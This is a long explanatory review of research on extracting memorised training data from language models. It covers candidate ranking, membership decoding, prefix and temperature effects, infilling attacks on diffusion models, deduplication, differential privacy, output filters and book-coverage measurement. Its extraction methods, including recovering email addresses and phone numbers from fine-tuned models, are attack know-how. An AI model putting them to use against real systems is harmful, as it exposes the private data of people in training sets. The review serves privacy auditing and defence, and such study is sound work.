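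**Compressed size** is meant to correct for text that is easy to predict. A candidate that repeats one phrase can have a very low perplexity without coming from the training data. Repetitive text also compresses to a small size with a tool such as zlib, so researchers divide the compressed size by the perplexity and prefer higher values. A repetitive candidate with a perplexity of 1.05 and a compressed size of 30 bytes scores about 29, so a varied candidate with a perplexity of 1.2 and a compressed size of 180 bytes, which scores 150, is preferred.

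Another correction is to divide a candidate's perplexity under a second model, the **reference model**, by its perplexity under the target model. A stock phrase might have a perplexity of 1.2 under the reference model and 1.1 under the target, a ratio of about 1.1. The details of a particular meeting might have perplexities of 6 and 1.1, a ratio of about 5.5, which suggests that the target model has information the reference model lacks. The signal is weaker if the reference model has memorised the same text.

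### Agreement among the samples

The outsider can also compare the candidates with one another, which requires no probabilities from the model. Samples of a memorised text tend to repeat it, while invented continuations usually differ. Maricato measures this with self-concentration, the average similarity between all pairs of samples:

self-concentration = Σ sim(cᵢ, cⱼ) / (N(N − 1)/2), summed over all pairs with i < j

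If three of four samples are identical and the fourth has a similarity of 0.1 to each of them, three pairs score 1 and three score 0.1, so self-concentration is 0.55. Maricato gives an example of two GitHub documents from the training data of Pythia 2.8B. For one, 24 samples contained only six distinct texts, and the model recovered the true suffix exactly. For the other, all 24 samples were different and none was close to the true suffix.

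Self-concentration describes the whole set of samples, so it doesn't say which one to choose. Zhang and colleagues instead count how many times each distinct candidate appears, rᵢ, and combine the count with the candidate's probability:

confidence(cᵢ) = rᵢ × Pr(cᵢ | prefix) / Σ rⱼ × Pr(cⱼ | prefix), summed over the distinct candidates

In one example, choosing by the model's likelihood alone would have selected a wrong suffix. The correct suffix appeared in 74 of 100 generations, and counting those repeats gave it the higher confidence.

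A less probable text can appear more often because the sampling settings change the probabilities. Zhang and colleagues used top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.7, which keeps only the top token whenever its probability is at least 0.7. Suppose the first token of a suffix is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A come 20 tokens with probability 0.9 each, and after B every token is certain. The model gives the text starting with A a probability of 0.6 × 0.9²⁰, or about 7%, and the text starting with B 40%. But top-p sampling makes all 20 tokens after A certain, so it generates the first text 60% of the time. Without such settings, the expected counts would be proportional to the probabilities, and counting repeats would add nothing for an outsider who already had the exact probabilities.

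On average, correct picks appeared 85 times in 100 generations and wrong ones 30 times, so the model can repeat a wrong answer quite often. Zhang and colleagues intended the confidence score to give the probability that a pick is right, but it was too high. It averaged about 0.85 overall, although only 63% of the picks were correct. The average was 0.95 for correct picks and 0.67 for wrong ones.

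Agreement can also be high without memorisation, since many models would continue a numbered list the same way. Maricato originally planned to use self-concentration for membership inference, but on MIMIR, adding it to a classifier that used only the words of the texts raised the AUROC by only 0.001.

### Early results

Zhang and colleagues compared these signals on GPT-Neo 1.3B. The table gives the share of the 1,000 test suffixes that each method picked correctly. The last column counts the correct picks that come before the hundredth error when the picks are ranked from best score to worst. It therefore measures how well a signal compares picks for different prefixes.

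| Ranking signal | Correct picks | Correct before the 100th error |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 51.3% | 32.2% |
| Compressed size | 49.7% | 25.6% |
| Reference model | 51.9% | 37.4% |
| Repeats and probability | 50.9% | 38.0% |
| Repeats and probability, with a trained prompt | 62.8% | 53.8% |

No signal was much better than perplexity at choosing among candidates for the same prefix. These candidates have the same length and usually the same subject, so their perplexities are already comparable. The reference model and the repeat counts help with comparing candidates for different prefixes, where perplexities are not comparable because a polite email ending is easier to predict than a table of measurements, whether or not the model has memorised either.

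The large improvement in the last row came mostly from better candidates. Zhang and colleagues used 12,600 known prefix–suffix pairs to train a soft prompt, which is a sequence of vectors placed before each prefix. It makes the model more likely to generate the true suffix. With the trained prompt, counting repeats raised the share of correct picks only from 62.3% to 62.8%, but raised the figure in the last column from 47.5% to 53.8%. An outsider would need the known pairs and enough access to the model to train such a prompt.

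Yu and colleagues also gained more from changing generation than from changing ranking on the same benchmark and model. Ranking by perplexity picked 37.0% of the suffixes correctly, and adding compressed size raised this to 37.1%. Their best ranking method, which gave a bonus to tokens with a probability above 0.9, reached 40.6%. Keeping the original ranking but lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.3 reached 48.9%.

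### Do more elaborate scores help?

In December 2025, Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine published a broader comparison, *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*. They tested likelihood and ten other scores on 1,000 passages from the same benchmark, with 20 candidates per prefix. One score, Min-K%, averages only the least probable fifth of a candidate's tokens, on the theory that even the hardest words of a memorised text should be fairly probable. Another, S-ReCaLL, compares the candidate's likelihood with and without the prefix, since a memorised suffix should depend strongly on the words before it.

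| Model | Correct picks by likelihood | Gain from the best score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 125M | 19.8% | 0.4 points |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 50.8% | 0.5 points |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 58.7% | 0.1 points |
| GPT-J 6B | 70.6% | 0.2 points |
| Pythia 410M | 29.8% | 0.4 points |
| Pythia 1.4B | 48.9% | 0.3 points |
| Pythia 2.8B | 56.0% | 0.3 points |
| Pythia 6.9B | 62.5% | none |

The best score never beat likelihood by more than half a percentage point. Even that gain overstates the benefit, because the best score varied between models and an outsider couldn't know in advance which one to use. On a larger set of 15,000 passages, the gain for GPT-Neo 1.3B was 0.2 points, from 49.0% to 49.2%. Some scores were worse than likelihood, including one that compares a text with its lower-case version. The bonus for high-confidence tokens, which had helped Yu and colleagues, gave no improvement.

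Ranking had a modest effect in this experiment. With one candidate, and therefore no ranking, 45.0% of the continuations from GPT-Neo 1.3B were correct. Ranking by likelihood raised this to 50.8% with 20 candidates and 51.1% with 100. The sampling settings strongly favoured probable tokens, so a single sample was already good. Ranking matters more when samples vary widely. In the Pythia 12B example, a random top-40 sample is correct only 16.2% of the time, but the true suffix would probably rank near the top of a larger set.

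About half of the top-ranked candidates from GPT-Neo 1.3B were wrong, so Al Sahili and colleagues also tested whether the scores could separate the correct picks from the wrong ones. The scores differed more on this test, with an AUROC of 0.826 for likelihood and 0.879 for S-ReCaLL. Including the prefix in the likelihood calculation lowered its AUROC to 0.700, probably because the probability of the prefix has little to do with whether the candidate is correct.

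With a threshold that accepts 5% of the wrong picks, S-ReCaLL accepts 40.9% of the correct ones. For 1,000 prefixes, it accepts about 208 correct suffixes and 25 wrong ones, so 89% of the accepted suffixes are correct. However, the outsider discards most of the correct picks. The 89% depends on the benchmark's unusually high share of memorised passages. If only 50 of the 1,000 picks were correct, the same threshold would accept about 20 correct suffixes and 48 wrong ones.

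Likelihood also worked well for phone numbers. Al Sahili and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on emails and used likelihood to separate correct from incorrect guesses of the phone numbers in them. The AUROC was 0.906 for Llama 3.2 1B and 0.913 for Qwen2.5 1.5B. S-ReCaLL was slightly better for Qwen (0.927) but worse for Llama (0.871).

A developer auditing its own model can use more information than an outsider. *AttenMIA* (2026) proposes a signal based on attention, the weights that set how much each token draws on the others, and applies it to extraction. This requires the model's internals and labelled examples to train a classifier, which someone using a public interface wouldn't have.

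### Membership decoding

Ranking cannot recover a suffix that is missing from the candidates, so Chen and Shokri (2026), in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, use membership signals while the model is generating the text. They first measure how far each training text is from exact recovery, using what they call k/n-correction. The true suffix has n tokens, and k is how many of them the model does not rank first when given all the true text before them. The Pythia 12B passage with one wrong token in 50 has k = 1 and n = 50. Greedy decoding reproduces a suffix only if k is 0.

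Chen and Shokri calculated k for the last ten tokens of 7,000 members from MIMIR. For Pythia 6.9B, k was 0 for 10.5% of the texts, 1 for 8.2% and 2 for 10.6%. Greedy decoding recovers only the texts with k = 0, so it misses the other 89.5%. The paper's statement that around 90% of partially memorised data remains unexplored is based on this figure.

Calling all of these texts partially memorised is too generous. At the most common values of k, 4 and 5, the model ranked only about half of the tokens first. A capable model can also predict many words of a text it has never seen, and these figures include no texts from outside the training data for comparison. The description better fits the texts with k = 1 or 2, about 19% of the total.

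Membership decoding is meant to correct the wrong tokens as they arise. At each step, it compares the 20 most probable tokens and favours those that are much more probable under the target model than under a small reference model. Suppose the target gives a common word a probability of 0.45 and an unusual surname 0.40, while the reference model gives them 0.40 and 0.01. Greedy decoding picks the common word, but membership decoding would favour the surname, because the gap between the two models' probabilities for it may mean the target was trained on this text. The gap could also arise because the target is larger and predicts text better in general.

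Picking the right continuation without the true text is possible but rarely works. On Pythia 6.9B, with Pythia 70M as the reference model, membership decoding recovered an average of 9.1% of the suffixes with k = 1 and 0.2% of those with k = 2. It also lost about 13% of the suffixes with k = 0, which greedy decoding always gets right. Weighting these rates by how common each group was in each type of text gives an overall recovery rate of about 10.2%, slightly below the 10.5% for greedy decoding.

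The method is useful because it recovers some different texts, equal to about 0.8% of the total. Someone who used both methods would often have two candidates and again need a way to choose between them. In another test, Chen and Shokri applied the method only at positions where greedy decoding had failed, with the true text up to that point as the prefix. The correct token was usually among the top 20, but membership decoding picked it less than 10% of the time. A provider can make the method harder to use by returning fewer token probabilities, or none.

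### Checking candidates elsewhere

An outsider doesn't need to rank the candidates if they can look up the true text. They can search for a passage from a published novel, a news article or an open-source program. If a model's training data is public, as it is for Pythia, they can search that too. In these cases, best-of-N realistically measures what the outsider can identify, because they can check all N candidates.

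This is useful in copyright cases, where the question is often whether the model can reproduce a published work. It helps less with private text, which an outsider usually cannot look up.

Maricato used a partial check that requires no lookup, testing whether the model produces the same string after an unrelated prefix. Pythia 6.9B reproduced the email address in 26.7% of 300 training documents that contained one. Excluding addresses that also appeared after an unrelated prefix reduced this to 21.3%. Maricato already had the true addresses, so every remaining match was correct. An outsider could use the same check to reject generic strings, but a string that appears only after the right prefix could still be made up.

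## What makes more or less text recoverable?

The same model can appear to have memorised a lot or very little, depending on how the tester prompts it. Prefix length has a large and consistent effect on how much text the model reproduces, while the effect of temperature varies between studies. The type of model and how its training data was prepared also matter.

### Prefix length

Longer prefixes usually recover more text, as Carlini and colleagues found in 2022. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues, 2026) measured the same effect in three newer models. For each of about 49,000 web passages from the Pile, it calculated the probability of a 32-token suffix after prefixes of three lengths. The table shows how many suffixes had a probability above roughly one in nine million.

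| Model | 32-token prefix | 64-token prefix | 128-token prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 116 | 384 | 659 |
| OLMo 2 7B Instruct | 87 | 325 | 582 |
| Falcon 7B Instruct | 44 | 285 | 571 |

Some of these suffixes may simply be predictable, since the threshold is very low and the study had no text from outside the training data for comparison. One of the study's examples is a web page that repeats the same error message. The prefix contains the message for lines 600 and 602 of a program, and the suffix is the message for line 604. A model could continue this pattern without having seen the page.

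A longer prefix does not always make members easier to tell from non-members. Maricato tested several prefix lengths on Pythia 2.8B and measured how much more of the true suffix the model recovered for members than for non-members. With a 16-token prefix, average 5-gram recall was already 0.13 higher for members. The gap was widest at around 32 tokens and then narrowed, because longer prefixes also helped the model predict non-members.

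Longer prefixes reduced the number of samples needed. With 16 tokens, about eight samples were needed to reach 90% of the difference found with 32. With 64 tokens, one sample was enough. More context concentrates the model's probability on fewer continuations, so additional samples mostly repeat the first.

These results apply mainly to code. With a 64-token prefix, recall on GitHub files was 0.71 for members and 0.27 for non-members, a difference of 0.44. The difference was 0.014 on Wikipedia and 0.013 on general web pages, and on scientific papers non-members scored slightly higher. The results therefore don't show that 16 tokens are enough to detect a memorised novel or news article.

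Hallinan and colleagues got their best results by using half of each text as the prefix. For the 512-word book excerpts they tested on GPT-3.5 Turbo, that is about 256 words, far more than 16 tokens. The two findings are compatible because the experiments fixed different lengths. In Maricato's standard setup the suffix is always 64 tokens, so a longer prefix adds context without shortening the suffix. Hallinan and colleagues fixed the total length, so every word added to the prefix left one less word to score.

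Splitting a document near the middle balances the amount of context GPT-3.5 gets against the length of the suffix it could match. With a 10% prefix, it would have about 51 words of context and would have to continue for 461 words, with many chances to drift from the original. With a 90% prefix, it would have plenty of context, but the 51-word suffix would offer few chances for a long distinctive match. The best proportion may well differ for longer documents.

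An auditor can recover more text by trying several prefix lengths. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, Ganesh and Farnadi, 2024) tested Pythia 6.9B on 100,000 sequences from the Pile, using prefixes of up to 500 tokens. The longest prefix recovered the most text, but some suffixes appeared only after a shorter one. Counting a suffix as extracted if any length worked therefore gave a higher extraction rate than using the longest prefix alone.

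Part of this gain comes from having more attempts, as with best-of-N. Even so, a text can pass a test with a long prefix and fail one with a short prefix. The gain was even larger when More and colleagues combined saved versions of the model from different points in training, which nearly doubled the extraction rate of any single version. An audit of only the latest version can miss text that users could have extracted from an earlier one.

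### Temperature and the number of samples

Hallinan and colleagues found that a temperature near 1 worked best for every similarity measure they tried. In Maricato's tests it hardly mattered. The difference in recall between members and non-members stayed between 0.122 and 0.135 for temperatures from 0.3 to 1.3 and top-p thresholds from 0.9 to 1. The two experiments had little in common:

| | Hallinan and colleagues | Maricato |
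|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-3.5 Turbo, a chat model | Pythia 2.8B, a completion model |
| Texts | 512-word book excerpts | Shorter texts from the Pile, including code |
| Similarity measure | Coverage, Creativity Index and longest common substring | 5-gram recall |
| Way of combining samples | Maximum | Pooled recall |
| Reported result | AUROC | Difference in average recall |

A likely explanation is that the models had memorised the texts to different degrees. Nearly all of Maricato's difference comes from GitHub files, and most of it appears with just one sample when the prefix is 64 tokens long. This suggests that the model gives most of the correct tokens in those files a probability close to 1, and temperature has little effect on such tokens. For example, if a token has a probability of 0.98 at temperature 1 and the only alternative has 0.02, the token's probability is 0.95 at temperature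 1.3 and almost 1 at temperature 0.3.

Temperature matters much more for less certain tokens. If the correct token has a probability of 0.2 and the two alternatives have 0.5 and 0.3, a temperature of 0.3 reduces the correct token's probability to about 0.04. A model that has only partly memorised a book will have many such tokens, so a low temperature would prevent most of the rare close copies that taking the maximum is meant to find. A high temperature would interrupt the copies with random words. Hallinan and colleagues similarly describe a trade-off between variety and staying close to the model's own distribution.

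The two studies' findings could also differ because they used different metrics. AUROC depends on how the texts rank against one another, so a change in temperature could alter it without changing the difference between the two averages. Calculating both metrics from the same samples would help separate these explanations, but neither study did so.

The best temperature also depends on whether the tester has the true suffix. Yu and colleagues had to choose one candidate without it, and they got many more suffixes right at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1. A low temperature improves the typical continuation, but a higher one produces more varied candidates, which helps a tester who can check them all against the true suffix.

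Hallinan and colleagues found that drawing more samples improved detection on BookMIA and other datasets, but in Maricato's test extra samples added little once the prefix reached 64 tokens.

### Text before the prefix

Many applications place other text, such as documents retrieved by a search system, before the user's words. This could make a model rely less on what it memorised. To test this, Satvaty and colleagues placed either the most related or the least related document from a collection of 67,655 before each prefix and recalculated the suffix probability.

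The table shows the effect of the related document on Llama 3 8B. The last two rows follow from the totals and overlaps in the paper.

| Suffixes above the threshold | 32-token prefix | 64-token prefix | 128-token prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the document | 116 | 384 | 659 |
| With the document | 95 | 387 | 672 |
| Above the threshold both times | 88 | 361 | 635 |
| Only with the document | 7 | 26 | 37 |

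With a 32-token prefix, the document pushed 28 suffixes below the threshold and brought 7 above it. With 128 tokens, it pushed 24 below and brought 37 above. Satvaty and colleagues conclude that context suppresses extraction more often than it enables it, but for this model and related documents, that holds only for the shortest prefix. Unrelated documents changed the totals by a similar amount or less. Retrieval is therefore poor protection against someone who has a long prefix.

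Most of the suffixes that changed status had been close to the threshold, but some had not. The probability of one fell from 5.7% without the document to about 3 in 10²² with it. Another suffix rose above the threshold only with a document, but the entire suffix appears earlier in its own prefix. The model could have copied it from there, so at least some of the newly extractable suffixes are poor evidence of memorisation.

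Altering the prefix reduces extraction more than adding text before it. When More and colleagues masked or removed 5% of the prefix's tokens at random, the extraction rate dropped sharply. Adding random numbers or letters before an intact prefix reduced the rate less, and even led to the extraction of a few suffixes that the clean prefix had not produced. This suggests that the model depends on an unbroken run of the original text.

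A chat template, the formatting that separates the user's turns from the assistant's, can have a larger effect than a retrieved document. Satvaty and colleagues found that it greatly lowered measured memorisation in all three models they tested. The template puts a marker between the prefix and the suffix, so the model has to start a reply with the suffix instead of continuing the passage as it appeared in training, and a low score does not mean the text is no longer memorised.

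### Many prompts for the same text

The usual test asks whether one particular prefix brings out a text. Dang and Mohaisen (2025), in *Memories Retrieved from Many Paths*, instead count how many different prompts do. They call these prompts prefixes, but an automated search constructs them and they need not resemble the text's real opening. A sequence s counts as memorised if the search finds at least P sufficiently different prompts that make the model output it exactly, where

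P = ⌈η × |s|⌉

Here |s| is the number of tokens in the sequence, and the brackets mean rounding up. The score η measures how well the model continues the sequence when given its opening. For every possible split between opening and continuation, Dang and Mohaisen multiply three quantities, then average the results over all splits: the number of remaining tokens divided by the number given, the geometric mean probability of the remaining tokens, and the share of positions the model gets right. A 20-token sentence with η = 0.12 needs three prompts, since 20 × 0.12 = 2.4, which rounds up to 3.

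One study tested Pythia 6.9B on 95 famous quotations and on versions with up to two words changed. By the study's definition, the model had memorised 84.2% of the originals but only 3.2% of the altered versions. For 94 of the 95 altered quotations, the search for a prompt that would produce the altered text at some point made the model produce the original instead. The search found no prompt for any of 1,000 random token sequences.

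The altered quotations are a useful control because they are ordinary sentences of almost the same difficulty, but they are not ideal because the memorised original competes with the altered version. Sentences from outside the training data would better show how often the search can force a model to output text it was not trained on. The random sequences are a weaker control because no language model readily produces gibberish.

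Dang and Mohaisen also report that the search succeeded in 90% of runs for memorised sequences and 10% for the others. This difference is largely due to the definition, since a sequence counts as memorised only if the search succeeds often enough. Oddly, the formula also means that the better a model continues a sequence from its opening, the more prompts the tester has to find before calling it memorised.

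The choice of test can reverse the effect of model size. When Dang and Mohaisen prompted Pythia models with the opening of each quotation, the smallest model completed 67% of the quotations and the largest 46%. Under their own definition of memorisation, the figures were 20% and 83%. Using the chat template also lowered the share of memorised quotations for the chat version of Llama 2 7B, from 89.5% to 20%.

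Dang and Mohaisen's search requires access to the model's internals, so it suits a developer or someone studying an open model. It measures how many routes lead to a text, but gives little indication of how often an ordinary user would come across one.

### Ordinary prompts

Models can also output training data to people who aren't trying to extract it. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) measured how often this happens in three completion models with public training data: Comma, DFM Decoder (Comma trained further, mostly on Danish) and OLMo 3 32B. They searched the training data for every run of words in the outputs, so a match could come from any document.

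The table shows the ranges across four combinations of model and training data. A match is a run of at least 50 tokens, excluding runs that only repeat one phrase.

| Prompt | Continuations with a match | Prompts with a match in at least one of 10 continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% | 3.3–7.2% |
| Unseen sentence similar to the training data | 1.4–2.8% | 10.7–16.2% |
| First 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% | 21.1–35.9% |

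The last column shows that matches after training prefixes are concentrated in some prompts. If every prefix had a 9% chance of producing a match, 61% would produce at least one in ten attempts, but at most 36% did. Some prefixes must produce training text repeatedly while many others never do, so extra samples add less than the average rate would suggest. Matches after everyday sentences are rarer but more evenly spread, and the share of sentences with at least one match in ten samples is almost as high as equal chances would predict.

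Models copy much less training text when prompted with ordinary sentences than with training prefixes, but they can copy more when given no prompt. In OLMo 3, 41.4% of unprompted outputs contained a match, compared with about 9% of continuations from training prefixes. A prefix test on randomly chosen documents can therefore underestimate how much training text a model will produce.

Most of the long unprompted matches were text that occurs many times in the training data, such as software licences, code and standard notices. For OLMo 3, 72 of the 100 matches that Barmina and colleagues examined were code or coding exercises. Reproducing such text is less worrying than reproducing private correspondence. Repetition does not explain every match, however. Comma produced matches to passages that occur only once in the training data in 6.6% of unprompted outputs, compared with 5.1% of outputs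 after training prefixes.

The study also shows that comparing each continuation only with its true suffix misses training text from other documents. Given a prefix from a training document, the models produced that document's true next 50 tokens in 1.0% to 2.2% of continuations, while 9.0% to 13.6% contained a long match with some training document. Part of this gap arises because the outputs ran to as many as 256 tokens, which left many places for a match to occur. But much of the training text in them came from documents other than the one being tested.

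The prompts were controlled examples rather than a sample of real requests, and none of the models had the training that turns a completion model into an assistant, so the rates for a commercial chatbot could be higher or lower.

### Models that fill gaps

Most language models generate text from left to right, so a prefix is the natural prompt. A diffusion language model starts with masked positions and fills them in over several steps, using the text on both sides. A test that supplies only a prefix doesn't measure what such a model can recover when given the text on both sides of a gap.

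*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extends the (n, p) measure to any pattern of masked tokens. An attempt succeeds if the model fills every masked position correctly. The ordinary prefix test is the case where all the masked tokens are at the end.

The number of filling steps matters because the model chooses all the tokens within one step independently. Suppose a two-word gap is equally likely to be "New York" or "Los Angeles". If the model fills both words at once, it writes "New York" a quarter of the time, and half the time it writes "New Angeles" or "Los York". If it fills the words one at a time, it writes "New York" half the time. Luo and colleagues prove that splitting a fixed filling order into smaller steps can't lower the chance of exact recovery, provided that additional correct context never makes the remaining tokens harder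 to recover.

They then compared a diffusion model and a left-to-right model, each with 1.1 billion parameters and the same training data. They trained both models further on the Enron emails, then prompted them with 3,000 prefixes that stopped just before an email address. The table gives the number of addresses each model had at least a 50% chance of producing in 10,000 attempts. LLaDA, a larger diffusion model, received the same further training.

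| Model | All tokens at once | One token at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model, 1.1B | 0 | 16 |
| Left-to-right model, 1.1B | – | 213 |
| LLaDA 8B | 9 | 179 |

In this test, the diffusion model leaked far less than the left-to-right model of the same size. Even LLaDA, with about seven times as many parameters, leaked slightly less than the left-to-right model. More attempts recovered more addresses from the diffusion models, but with diminishing returns.

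Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, argue that prefix tests make diffusion language models look safer than they are. They trained two such models for five passes over 10,000 texts from the Pile, then tested whether the models could fill in the missing half of 100-token passages. LLaDA recovered 0.18% of the passages exactly when given the first 50 tokens, and 0.41% when given 25 tokens at each end. The rates for Dream 7B were 0.04% and 0.14%.

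These low rates come from repeated training on a small dataset, so they are not estimates of how much the released models had memorised. They show that the position of the visible text matters as well as its length. When the 50 visible tokens were scattered at random, LLaDA filled 56% of the gaps correctly, because many single words are easy to guess from their neighbours, but it completed only 0.37% of the passages.

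The difference was larger for private details. Wang and Asokan trained the models on Enron emails and masked only the email addresses, as if the tester had a redacted copy of the training data. LLaDA recovered 40.5% of the addresses this way, and 16.3% when given only the text before them. Before it was trained on the emails, it recovered 1.4% from the same redacted text, so most of the correct answers must come from the training rather than guessing.

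A left-to-right model can also benefit from the text after a gap. Llama 2 7B recovered 35.9% of the email addresses from the preceding text alone. Wang and Asokan then had it generate 16 candidates for each gap, added the text that followed, and chose the candidate with the lowest perplexity. This raised recovery to 49.9%. Llama 2 still leaked more addresses than LLaDA, which recovered 40.5% when it could also use the surrounding text. The prefix test had understated what both models could reveal.

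Like Luo and colleagues, Wang and Asokan found that using more filling steps increased recovery. Letting LLaDA fill positions in any order also recovered more text than making it fill small blocks from left to right. Temperature made little difference below 1. A developer could reduce leakage by using fewer steps, but the quality of the text would probably suffer.

### Removing duplicates from the training data

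Because repeated text is easier to extract, developers often remove duplicates before training. EleutherAI released a second set of Pythia models trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile. More and colleagues tested both sets for continuations of up to 500 tokens and found clearly lower extraction rates for the second set.

Maricato found that deduplicating the training data did not reduce leakage of private identifiers. In a test of 500 documents that each contained an email address or phone number, the standard Pythia 2.8B leaked 12.8% of the identifiers and the version trained on deduplicated data leaked 14.0%. These figures exclude identifiers that the model also produced after an unrelated prefix.

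Chance could easily produce this difference. Before that exclusion, both models reproduced the same 77 identifiers, the standard model reproduced another nine, and the deduplicated model another 13. If the two models were equally likely to leak, a split at least this uneven would occur about half the time (p = 0.52).

Deduplication may still have an effect, since a test with 500 documents could easily miss a reduction of a few percentage points. Extra passes over the data may also have cancelled out some of the benefit. Deduplication shrank the Pile from about 300 billion tokens to 207 billion, but EleutherAI trained both models on about 300 billion tokens in total, so the deduplicated model went through its data about one and a half times.

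The two studies also measured different things. Deduplication of this kind removes documents that are nearly identical as a whole, which should reduce memorisation of long passages. But an email address can appear at the bottom of hundreds of different messages, all of which would remain. This could explain why deduplication reduced long copies but not leaked identifiers, although neither study tested this explanation.

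### Differential privacy and output filters

Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can influence the model. Developers usually achieve this by capping each example's effect on every update to the weights and adding random noise. If the protected unit is a document, the guarantee for any possible outcome is

Pr(outcome | trained with the document) ≤ e^ε × Pr(outcome | trained without it) + δ

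Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection. The guarantee holds however many samples someone draws, because the outcome it bounds can be "at least one of N continuations matches the true suffix". If the chance of a match would be one in a million without the document and ε is 2, training on the document can raise it to at most about 7.4 in a million, plus δ.

Differential privacy's guarantee weakens quickly for repeated text. If ten documents contain the same passage, the factor e^ε becomes e^(10ε). With ε = 2, that is about 485 million, which is too large to provide meaningful protection. Differential privacy therefore works best with deduplication, or with a protected unit that covers all of one person's documents.

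The noise added by differential privacy also makes the model less accurate. Hallinan and colleagues note that its guarantees can be too conservative and reduce the model's usefulness too much, so companies mostly rely on practical tests of leakage. Maricato still recommends differential privacy as the only protection with a guarantee, but did not test a model trained with it.

An output filter blocks responses that contain protected text and leaves the model unchanged. Maricato considers this promising for known identifiers, because a leaked identifier is an exact string that software can look up. The filter should ignore differences in spacing and punctuation, since a phone number is just as revealing without dashes. The company also needs a secure list of everything it wants to protect.

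Filters that block only complete, exact copies are less suitable for long passages. When More and colleagues accepted continuations that were at least 95% similar to the true text, the extraction rate was about twice as high as with exact matching. They did not test a filter, but such a filter would miss the additional matches.

A filter that checks for shorter runs of matching tokens would catch many lightly altered copies, depending on where the changes fall. If a model altered 25 evenly spaced tokens in a 500-token passage, no unchanged run would be longer than about 19 tokens, so a filter that checked for 50-token runs would miss the passage. Lowering the limit to 15 tokens would catch it, but would also block more quotations and stock phrases. No filter helps once a developer has released the model's weights, because anyone can then run the model without it.

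## How much of a whole document can be rebuilt?

The suffix probability describes one short passage, but a copyright claim usually concerns a whole book or article. In their study of books, Cooper and colleagues repeat the test along a document's entire text and measure how much of the text the successful passages cover.

### Sliding a window along the text

The window is 100 tokens long, with a 50-token prefix followed by the 50-token true suffix. The tester calculates the suffix probability, moves the window ten characters forward and repeats this until the end of the document. *The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters, which gives about 27,000 windows. The model scores each window in one pass, without generating any text.

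The windows overlap heavily because an outsider doesn't know how the developer divided the book into training sequences. A passage that the model fails to continue from one starting point may be easy to extract from another a few words later.

Document coverage is the share of the document's characters that lie in at least one suffix whose probability reaches a threshold τ:

coverage(τ) = |⋃ span(z)| / L, over all windows z with p_z ≥ τ

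Here span(z) is the set of character positions in the suffix of window z, and L is the length of the document in characters. The union ⋃ counts each position once, even if several suffixes contain it.

Suppose a text has 1,000 characters, and a tester scores four windows:

| Window | Characters in the suffix | Suffix probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 201–400 | 30% |
| B | 301–500 | 2% |
| C | 401–600 | 0.04% |
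| D | 701–900 | 15% |

At a threshold of 0.1%, windows A, B and D count. A and B overlap, and together they cover characters 201 to 500. D adds another 200 characters, so document coverage is 500/1,000, or 50%. Adding the three lengths would wrongly give 60%. At a threshold of 10%, B no longer counts and coverage falls to 40%. Coverage cannot reach 100% at any threshold, because the first 200 characters serve only as a prefix.

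A suffix of 50 tokens has roughly 200 characters, so if the window moves ten characters at a time, each character appears in about 20 suffixes. The character counts toward coverage if at least one of those suffixes is extracted. As with best-of-N, more attempts can only raise the result. Moving the window 200 characters at a time would probably give a lower figure for the same book and model, so coverage figures are comparable only if the windows and steps are the same.

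### How much coverage varies between books

In the first version of the study, Cooper and colleagues tested 13 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The later version covers 14 models and 200 books. The books come from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers, including Meta, used as training data. Cooper and colleagues chose 100 of the books at random. The other 100 include popular and obscure titles and works by authors who sued Meta, so the 200 are not a representative sample.

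Most of the models reproduced almost nothing from most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was about 96.3% at a threshold of 0.1%, which Cooper and colleagues checked on books the models had not trained on. Its coverage of George Orwell's *1984* was also nearly complete at that threshold, and still 54% at a threshold of 25%. Each suffix that counts at the 25% threshold would take four attempts or fewer on average to generate.

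The next table compares *Harry Potter* with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. All three models had both books in their training data.

| Model | Book | Coverage at 1% | At 10% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
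| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

Training on a book is not enough for a model to memorise it. Model size doesn't explain all of the variation, since Llama 1 65B is nearly as large as Llama 3.1 70B but has far lower coverage of *Harry Potter*. Pythia 12B has higher coverage of *Sandman Slim* at the highest threshold than the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, but both figures are so small that a copyright notice or a famous quotation found in many other documents could account for the difference.

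Popular books tend to have the highest coverage, probably because passages from them are repeated elsewhere in the training data. But some models memorise much less of a popular book than others. Coverage of *The Alchemist* was 49.1% for Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 3.9% for DeepSeek V1 67B and 5.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B. The developers of the DeepSeek and Qwen models have not disclosed whether they used Books3.

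Coverage also depends on prefix length. For Llama 3.1 70B and Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, coverage was about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes and nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. A low figure from short prefixes is therefore weak evidence that a model has memorised little of a book.

### Why an average hides this

Earlier research mostly reported an average extraction rate over randomly chosen passages, which doesn't show how the memorised text is spread across books. For Llama 3.1 70B and Books3, that average is about 0.6%. It would be the same whether the model had memorised 0.6% of every book, a few pages each, or all of six books in every thousand and nothing from the others.

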